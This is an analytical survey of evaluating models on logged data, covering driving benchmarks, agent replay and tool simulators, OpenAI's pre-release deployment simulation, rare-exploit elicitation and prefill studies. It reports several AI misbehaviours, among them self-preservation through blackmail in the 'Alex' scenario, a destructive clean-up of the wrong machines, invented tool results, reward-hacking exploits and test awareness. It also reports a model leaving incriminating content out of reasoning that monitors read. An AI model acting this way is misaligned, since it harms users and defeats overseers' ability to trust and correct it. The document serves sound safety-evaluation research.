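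The two correlations are hard to compare because they cover different methods and use different closed-loop scoring rules. Only three methods appear in both. The NAVSIM score ranks them correctly, while distance ranks them in reverse. This favours NAVSIM, but a random ranking of three methods would be correct one time in six.

Despite the correlation of 0.90, NAVSIM orders three of the 28 pairs of methods wrongly. All three pairs are among its top five methods, from which a developer would probably choose. Two of the errors involve SafeDrive, which came third in NAVSIM and fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive caution. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but made less progress than the two methods ranked above it. They argue that such caution leads to timeouts and penalties for slowness in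 closed-loop driving.

That explanation is plausible, but their data support it only in part. SafeDrive's progress score in NAVSIM was 84.3, higher than those of Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), the two methods that overtook it in the closed-loop comparison. The rules for that comparison also report slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the main score. Caution could still have done harm in other ways, such as by making the car wait for a gap in traffic that never came. Checking this would require examining the closed-loop runs. Chance may also have contributed, since the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs and SafeDrive was only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

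Wang and colleagues suggest two general reasons for the remaining disagreement. First, small deviations accumulate. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. Second, recorded drivers don't react. A car that cuts in sharply can look safe if the vehicle behind stays on its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve.

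Other studies find that open-loop and closed-loop tests agree only partly. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 planning competition in which the best open-loop method did poorly in closed-loop driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five methods. VAD stayed closest to the human paths, but UniAD drove best, and AD-MLP came last on both measures. The researchers suggest that open-loop tests are more informative when the recorded situations are hard and varied.

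Open-loop and closed-loop results may agree better within one family of models. Wang and colleagues report that a team at Waymo, the self-driving company, found a power law linking open-loop error to closed-loop failures as it scaled up a single design. The relationship did not hold across designs. A developer who has measured that curve could use open-loop tests to predict whether a larger model of the same design will fail less often. The curve would not show how the car fails, which an explanation needs to cover.

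### Replaying an agent with recorded tool outputs

A language-model agent's environment is often a set of tools, such as databases and search engines. An analyst can test a new model on an old case without touching those systems by running the model and answering its tool calls with the recorded outputs. Vispute and Kadam (2026) call this *mock replay* in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*.

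Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent investigating why users cannot connect to a database. The agent confirms that the database's network name leads to the right addresses. It then checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections, and finds that the one on node 3 is down. It changes its plan, examines node 3 and concludes that the machine ran out of memory. To test a newer model, the analyst replays the case with the same tool outputs and compares the new model's conclusions with the original's after each step and at the end. Vispute and Kadam propose doing this for 50 past incidents but have not yet run the evaluation.

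Mock replay works well as long as the new model makes the same calls as the old agent. If the new model instead checks memory use on node 3 straight after the network check, the record contains no result to return, because the old agent never made that call. Vispute and Kadam do not give a rule for this case, and the choice of rule determines what the test measures.

| Response to a call missing from the record | What the analyst learns |
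|---|---|
| Return the next recorded output anyway | How the model reacts to an answer to a different question |
| Return an error | How the model copes with a broken tool |
| Query the live system | How it reacts to today's memory use, not that of the incident |
| Have a simulator invent an answer | How it reacts to a plausible answer that may be false |
| Stop the replay | What it does up to this point |

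Returning the next recorded output is the most misleading option. It would show the new model that the listener on node 3 is down, even though the model never checked. If the model then reached the right diagnosis, the analyst would credit it with an investigation that the old agent had mostly done.

Stopping is cleaner, but the completed replays are then a biased sample, because they are the cases where the new model behaved like the old one. Suppose 30 of 50 replays finish and the diagnoses match in 29. If the other 20 could have gone either way, agreement over all 50 is between 58% and 98%, so the analyst should not report the 97% from the finished replays as the overall figure.

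Replay software can also miss a mismatch between the rerun and the record. The system in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the record, but it does not detect when the same steps occur in a different order. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has an experimental mode for changing past events. If an analyst changes a model's response, the rerun uses the new response, but changing a tool's output alters only the saved record. The analyst could therefore conclude that the agent ignored a new tool result it had never received.

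Replay is more reliable when the analyst wants to test one component. Chawla and Koul replay the steps before a failure, then run the rest live with new code. In one of their six test incidents, an agent that was asked to trade about $1,000 of stock sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. Their test failed the original trading tool and passed a version with a spending limit. A replay that took every output from the record could not distinguish the two versions, because it never ran the tool. This method still tests only the recorded case. Of 192 small changes that Chawla and Koul made to the repaired tools, 110 could not affect the result on the recorded inputs.

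### How soon runs leave the record

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how quickly a new model departs from an old model's run. The agents fixed software bugs using either a small or a large version of Qwen3. After each original run finished, Gonuguntla used a fresh environment to rebuild the files as they stood 30% or 70% of the way through, then let either the same model or the other one continue from that point. The same-model runs served as a control, since a model may not repeat itself exactly.

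| Model before and after the switch | First action differs (early switch) | Recorded states still valid (early switch) | Recorded states still valid (late switch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, then large | 74% | 3% | 34% |
| Small throughout | 35% | 27% | 63% |
| Large, then small | 77% | 8% | 39% |
| Large throughout | 6% | 74% | 86% |

After an early switch, more than 90% of the remaining recorded states did not match the new run. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because any difference in the text of a command counted as a departure, even though two differently worded commands can display the same file and leave the project unchanged.

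Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the results of switching models. The prediction for each switched run was the result of the new model's own complete run on the same task. These predictions were right at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The three switched runs that succeeded had all been predicted to fail, and the two predicted to succeed failed. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Both models also solved at most 3% of tasks, and more capable models might depart from the record either more or less often.

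Control runs matter for any replay study because an agent can act differently each time it is given the same case. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents several times on the same simulated financial cases. One agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three trials for 84% of data-error cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not read the agent's decision, and the logs do not show when this happened.

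Final results also vary between runs of the same setup. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites a comparison of coding agents in which a median of 13% of tasks switched between pass and fail when researchers reran the same setup. The median was also 13% when they switched to different agent software. An analyst who finds that a new model's results differ from the record in 13% of cases should therefore rerun the old model before attributing the difference to the new one.

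### Simulators that learn from the log

A simulator can respond to tool calls that the record lacks. The analyst can write one by hand or use a language model to simulate the tools' responses, as OpenAI has done. The analyst can also train a *world model*, a network that learns from logs to predict how an environment responds to actions, then run the deployed policy inside the world model and use the simulated runs for off-policy evaluation.

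*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a world model called ADWM for this purpose. It compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. To produce the next observation, it starts with random noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by the history and the agent's latest action. A small adapter converts the result into a form the deployed model can read, the model chooses another action, and the cycle repeats. Other parts of the network predict the reward and when the run ends.

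ADWM also steers each new observation towards ones after which the deployed policy is likely to take the actions the simulator predicts. The paper says that, with a perfect model of the log and the steering at full strength, this reproduces the deployed policy's runs exactly. However, the derivation omits a division by the logging policy's probabilities, which can make page frequencies wrong. For example, suppose a click leads to page A or page B with equal probability. On page A, both the logging policy and the deployed policy always press the same button. On page B, each chooses evenly between two buttons. The paper's formula gives page A a weight of 1 and page B a weight of 0.5, so page A appears two-thirds of the time. On the real website, page A would still appear half the time, because the page depends on the click, not on which policy clicked.

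The researchers tested ADWM on question answering (HotpotQA), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). For each deployed model, they created five versions that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They compared ADWM's ranking of the versions with the ranking from real runs. The rank correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. The best standard method in the comparison averaged 0.48.

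This is an easy test, because an agent usually does worse the more often it acts at random. One of the standard methods originally assumed this in its formula and reached a correlation of about 0.9 on every task. Liu and colleagues rightly removed the assumption before the comparison, but the original scores show that a high correlation here does not require a good simulator. ADWM's rankings were also unstable, with correlations on one ALFWorld test ranging from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds.

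The estimated scores themselves were much too high:

| Task | Deployed model: real score | Deployed model: ADWM's estimate | Random actions only: real score | Random actions only: ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first model | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, later model | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
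| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

For the later ALFWorld model, ADWM gave an agent that acted at random a score of 0.778, although that agent never succeeded in 72 real attempts. The estimate was 0.78 too high for the random agent but 0.54 too high for the deployed model, so subtracting a fixed correction would not help. Someone explaining the agent's behaviour from these simulated runs would conclude that the choice of action hardly matters, but in real runs the deployed model succeeded 25% of the time and the random agent never did.

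The logs may be part of the reason. Success was rare in all of them, so the researchers repeated successful runs five times in the training data, which probably raised the predictions. For the first ALFWorld model, the log held 256 runs by a general-purpose Llama model, and only about nine succeeded, too few for a simulator to learn much about success.

In the other tests, the logging models were closely related to the deployed one. For HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, the log came from the model that developers had trained further to make the deployed model. For WebShop and the later ALFWorld model, the log also included runs by other versions from the same training series. No log contained runs by the deployed model, but the tests do not show how ADWM would perform on a model from a different family. Liu and colleagues also did not test how the size or variety of the log affected the results.

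### Choosing a test

An analyst who relies on replay alone should make claims only about single decisions. She can give the old and new models the complete recorded input several times each and note the next action each time. In the database case, she could report how often each model checks the listeners after seeing the network result. If she continues the replay, she should stop at the first call that does not match the record and report how many cases stopped at a mismatch.

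To make claims about longer runs, a researcher needs a simulator whose error she has measured. She can run several agents in both the simulator and the real environment, including some that behave like the deployed one, and compare the behaviour she wants to explain. Comparing success rates alone may not be enough, because a simulator could predict them well and still get the order of tool calls wrong. Small errors also add up over a run. If 2% of simulated observations are wrong, a 30-step run has a 45% chance of containing at least one error, so she should measure the simulator's error on runs as long as those she wants to describe.

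If the log has too few relevant cases to build a simulator, or the simulator's error is too large to support the claim, the remaining option is a limited live trial. Liu and colleagues suggest a small number of real runs for the agents that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart. The database agent in the example was only allowed to read monitoring data, so engineers could let a new model investigate new incidents alongside the old one at little risk. For tools that delete files or send payments, Chawla and Koul recommend a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. Past incidents cannot serve as live trials because the machines are no longer in the state that caused the failure.

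## Rerunning a new model on an old model's conversations

A developer who replays only single decisions can still describe a model's overall behaviour by replaying a very large number of them. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI's researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, remove that model's last reply and have the new model write its own. They count how many of the new replies contain misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

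Here the new model is the policy and the old conversations supply the situations, the same combination that misled the analyst at the junction. The risk may be lower with chatbots. Users write the first message before the model has done anything, and every second message after that, so a new model may change the mix of situations only slightly.

### The procedure

Deployment simulation has five steps:

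1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, Y. For each one they keep the prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model, X, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a way of measuring each kind, and record how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
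5. After release, they apply the same measures to real conversations with X.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for replies by model X to prefixes from model Y. They had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the last reply, using prompts that told it what to look for. Fixing these prompts in advance stops anyone from adjusting a grader until the forecast looks right, but it doesn't make the grader accurate. If the grader misses some kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast and the measured outcome will agree, and both will be too low.

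The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts give little evidence of how the models handle documents.

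Of the 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that the model never did.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

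### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already tested new models on *challenging prompts*, conversations it had selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. Nine categories had such a test, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, simulation was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

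Three of the six failures of the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. The two methods disagreed only in the two cases about violent wrongdoing. It is fair to count the extremism cases, because a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting. But there are only 13 cases in total, and only four come from GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts.

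Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 cases per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7.

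These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some categories are always far more common than others. Copying GPT-5.2's rates would have forecast GPT-5.4's about as well. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for copying, and a median error of about 1.5 for both. The table shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

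| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat copying. Simulation won in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measured how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, and simulation's misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its excellent forecast for tool results.

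They point out that simulation won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Sorting the categories this way puts copying at a disadvantage, because copying is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also cannot sort them this way before release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change.

The team also registered a prediction that simulation would forecast rates better than the challenging prompts. Simulation was closer in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, which raised the p-value from 0.006. They therefore don't treat the result as confirming their prediction.

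*Calculator hacking*, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. In a retrospective test, the automated audit would have found it before release. This is the best evidence that old prefixes can reveal new behaviour. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 21 times too low, whereas copying the old rate would have given an estimate about three times too low.

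The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misalignment, as the team had also predicted. If the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, no new kind occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That assumption has had little testing, because calculator hacking is the only new behaviour on which anyone could check the audit.

### Old prefixes or an unrealistic test

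A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations. Let $r$ be a simulated rate and $r_{\text{real}}$ the rate in production. The error of the forecast is then a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_{\text{real}}(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_{\text{real}}(5.4)}$$

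The middle ratio measures the error due to old prefixes, since only the prefixes differ and not the model or the environment. The ratio on the right measures the error due to the environment, since its prefixes come from the same model's deployment.

Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, simulation on GPT-5.4's own prefixes gives 10, and simulation on GPT-5.2's prefixes gives 20. The simulated environment cuts the rate to a third and the old prefixes double it, so the forecast of 20 is off by a factor of only 1.5. If a developer fixed the environment but kept the old prefixes, the forecast would get worse, rising to about 60, twice the real rate.

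Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so old prefixes can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

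This is encouraging for anyone describing a chatbot from its predecessor's conversations, but the 2.5 figure is uncertain. The team measured it inside the faulty environment, where a browser tool may behave so differently that the model hardly ever misuses it. Calculator hacking would then be rare on both sets of prefixes, and comparing them would show little even if the real difference is large. The counts are also small, since a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is only three or four cases in a sample of 200,000 replies.

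The figure also comes from consecutive versions of one product. Suppose the next version can read and send a user's email. None of the old prefixes would contain an inbox, so simulation could not show what the model does with one, however many old conversations the researchers used. People will also give a new model longer and riskier jobs if it is much better at programming than the old one. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to such sudden changes.

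Even without a new model, the mix of conversations changes over time. The rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than between that model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get a broad sample, but now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

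### What a single reply leaves out

Because simulation stops after one reply, it gives a rate per reply, not per conversation. Suppose a model encourages unhealthy dependence in 1 reply out of 1,000, and every conversation has ten replies. If the bad replies occur independently, about 1% of conversations contain at least one. If they occur only in conversations where all ten replies are bad, 0.1% of conversations are affected. The forecast is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, but the two patterns need different explanations and remedies.

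Simulation also cannot show how a user would respond to the new reply. A slightly more flattering model might draw out more personal messages, which lead to more flattery, and so on. The comparison of prefixes captures part of this effect, because GPT-5.4's own prefixes contain its earlier replies and the users' reactions to them. But researchers can make that comparison only once the model has users. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This supports using single replies to forecast rates, but is little evidence of how whole conversations develop.

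The limitation matters more for agents, which can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents of unwanted behaviour, then added monitoring of whole runs. It advises developers to match their tests to real runs in both length and mix of tasks. Simulating one final turn can't meet that standard when the work spans many turns, although a coding agent may make many tool calls in a single turn.

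### Whether the model notices the test

A realistic prefix should make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model classify whole conversations as tests or real use. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment and, separately, for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

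The classifier labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests. Metagaming occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of conversations from the two groups of alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

However, the simulated conversations used GPT-5.2's own prefixes, so the experiment shows only that simulation itself did not reveal to the model that it was being tested. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment did not test whether a new model would detect this.

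### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run. Giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the damage that testing is meant to prevent, and the recording has no output for any new call the model makes. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the missing outputs. Williams and colleagues developed this *tool simulator* on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5 was the unreleased model being tested.

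The simulator could use four sources of information:

- **The original run.** It can return the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one, including passing failures such as a lost connection. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
- **The code as it stood at the time**, in an isolated copy where the simulator can run commands that need no network.
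- **A database of past tool calls and their results**, which shows what real outputs look like.
- **Read-only access to network services**, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending for the same run and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

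The second figure shows that this judge could no longer tell the endings apart, though a better one might. The researchers improved the prompts for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test harder to pass, but the simulator and the judge were the same model and may have had the same blind spots. A convincing output can also be false. If the simulator invents a successful backup and the model then deletes the original files, the run looks realistic, but in a real run the backup might have failed and the model might have stopped.

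Agreement between simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is therefore better evidence. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own internal runs, the simulated rates were roughly within the error bars of the real rates.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since used the method in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns of significant biases in some of its estimates. For example, an apparent rise in fabricated facts may partly be an error caused by removing users' personal details from the logs. Protecting privacy can therefore change a log in ways that affect the explanation.

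OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead compares one simulation with another. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, answered the same kind of prefixes in the same environment. If the environment halves every model's measured rate, the ratio between two models will still be right. But the ratio will be wrong if an error affects only one of them, as when a new model relies on a tool that the environment simulates badly.

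This approach predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in harmful responses about mental health. OpenAI called a change significant if there was less than a 10% probability of a change that large occurring by chance, and did not correct for the number of categories tested. In 20 such tests, chance alone would produce about two significant changes.

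OpenAI could not report in the card how accurate the GPT-5.5 forecasts had been, because it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new production rates were no longer comparable. A developer can avoid this by running the old measures alongside the new ones until the comparison is complete.

The card does contain one useful check. Simulation on internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions at severity level 3, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of its actual use inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines, but it could not find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others instead.

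The simulation predicted that GPT-6 Astra would improve on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rough 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 30% to 70%.

The improvement is also harder to interpret because Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A comment under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that such remarks often follow tool errors or a file that has changed since the model last read it. A tool simulator could easily produce such inconsistencies. When OpenAI left out runs in which either model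 mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but that filter can't remove runs where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The monitor relies on that reasoning to judge misbehaviour, so some of the reduction could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. Measuring how often the monitor catches known misbehaviour by each model in these coding tasks would help settle this.

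### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations and had three GPT-5-series models write a new last reply to each. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

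*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. An auditor could use estimates like these to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a rate is 10 or 30 per 100,000. Running GPT-5.1 on WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were two years old and came from models that had never behaved that way.

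The errors were larger, by a factor of about 37 on average, for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents and tools. Around two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A dataset like this barely covers long tasks, so a low rate of a particular failure in WildChat is weak evidence of how often an agent that works for hours would fail in that way.

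Auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader often needs to see the uncertainty in the reasoning to tell that the model concealed it.

A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing for serious misalignment in artificial conversations, and the two tests ranked these models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Ordinary conversations may reveal a tendency towards serious misalignment, or both tests may mostly measure general quality, such as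 how often a model makes things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models, though a different OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. By the rule of three, finding none would show only that the rate is below about 3 in a million.

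Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this with weights. Suppose an agent holds administrator passwords in 1 conversation out of 1,000, and all the failures occur in those conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations overall then occurs once in 10,000 of these. A simulation of 100,000 such conversations would contain about ten failures, and multiplying their rate by 0.001 gives the correct overall rate. The difficulty is knowing which conversations are risky, since the estimate would omit any failures among agents without passwords.

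The research group EleutherAI tried to elicit rare behaviour by changing the prefix. It studied *exploits*, programs that pass a faulty automatic check without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce exploits, and developers would like to detect this early. EleutherAI imitated this learning process by training a small open model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of exploits and saving copies as training progressed.

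To find exploits while they were still rare, the researchers trained a second copy of the model, the *donor*, to produce exploits without showing it any reasoning. When they let the donor reason, it often wrote about how to cheat the check. They began the original model's reasoning with the donor's opening words and let it continue. The original model then produced many more exploits, so they corrected the rate with importance weights, dividing the original model's probability of writing each opening by the donor's. If the donor writes an opening once in 1,000 attempts and the original model once in ten million, each exploit that follows counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

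The researchers also measured the true rates by letting the model attempt each problem repeatedly without a borrowed opening.

| Training checkpoint | Weighted estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were about 60 to 100,000 times too low. At checkpoint 76, the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates became reasonably close only when exploits were common enough to count directly.

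The early exploits explain much of the failure. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned normally and written a program that happened to exploit the check. The donor's openings nearly always led towards deliberate cheating, so they missed this route, which was the most common one. Weighting could not correct for this because it only changes how much each sampled opening counts and cannot supply missing ones.

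The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated six kinds of exploit that later appeared in more than 10% of a model's attempts from ten cases that did not reach that rate. Openings from an unrelated donor model or a prompted Claude model did worse. But eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, which makes them easy to tell apart. EleutherAI says the method still needs testing in real reinforcement learning, where a developer would have to predict which exploits emerge from a single training run. Until then, a rising estimate is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a low estimate is not evidence that exploits are rare.

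## Explaining a model through text it did not write

EleutherAI started a model's reasoning with text from another model to make a rare behaviour more common. Researchers also insert or edit text in a model's own turn to find out why it acts as it does. For example, they might add a sentence of doubt to its reasoning, let it continue, and count how often its decision changes.

A *prefill* is text that someone else places in the model's turn. Because a language model's state includes all the text so far, a prefill puts the model in a state that the researchers chose. The model's continuation comes from the policy they want to explain, but the model might rarely reach that state by itself, so the data are off-policy.

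Inserted text is a problem when it differs from what the model would have written in a way that affects what follows. Low probability alone is not a problem, because almost any exact sentence is improbable, including the ones the model writes.

### Foreign sentences and the model's own

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared inserted text that the model did not write with sentences that it wrote itself. In the main scenario, adapted from an Anthropic study, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle, an executive, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The model might accept being wiped, argue that it is useful to the company, or threaten to expose the affair. A second scenario concerned whistleblowing.

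Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to explain its choice, because a sentence can accompany a decision without causing it. In a separate experiment, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled the reasoning. They kept it up to some point, had the model write the rest many times, and compared the outcomes.

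The researchers wanted to know whether certain kinds of sentence would deter blackmail, such as those that express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. They wrote some of the foreign sentences themselves and took others from other models' reasoning and from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model write candidate sentences at the chosen point and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

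Foreign sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing only slightly. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers intervened at the five most influential points in the reasoning or at random ones.

They also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The model might ignore the new sentence, acknowledge it but keep its plan, or change the plan.

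| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Researchers | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other runs | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
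| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, 25% to 28% of foreign sentences had no local effect, compared with 11% of resampled ones. Sentences from the model's other runs were no more likely to have a local effect than those from other authors. Whether a sentence fits the reasoning around it seems to matter more than who wrote it.

### Why the two methods disagree

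The table explains only part of the difference in outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, resampling mostly turned ignored sentences into acknowledged ones. The share of changed plans rose only from 62–65% to 67%, which seems too little to explain a much larger fall in blackmail.

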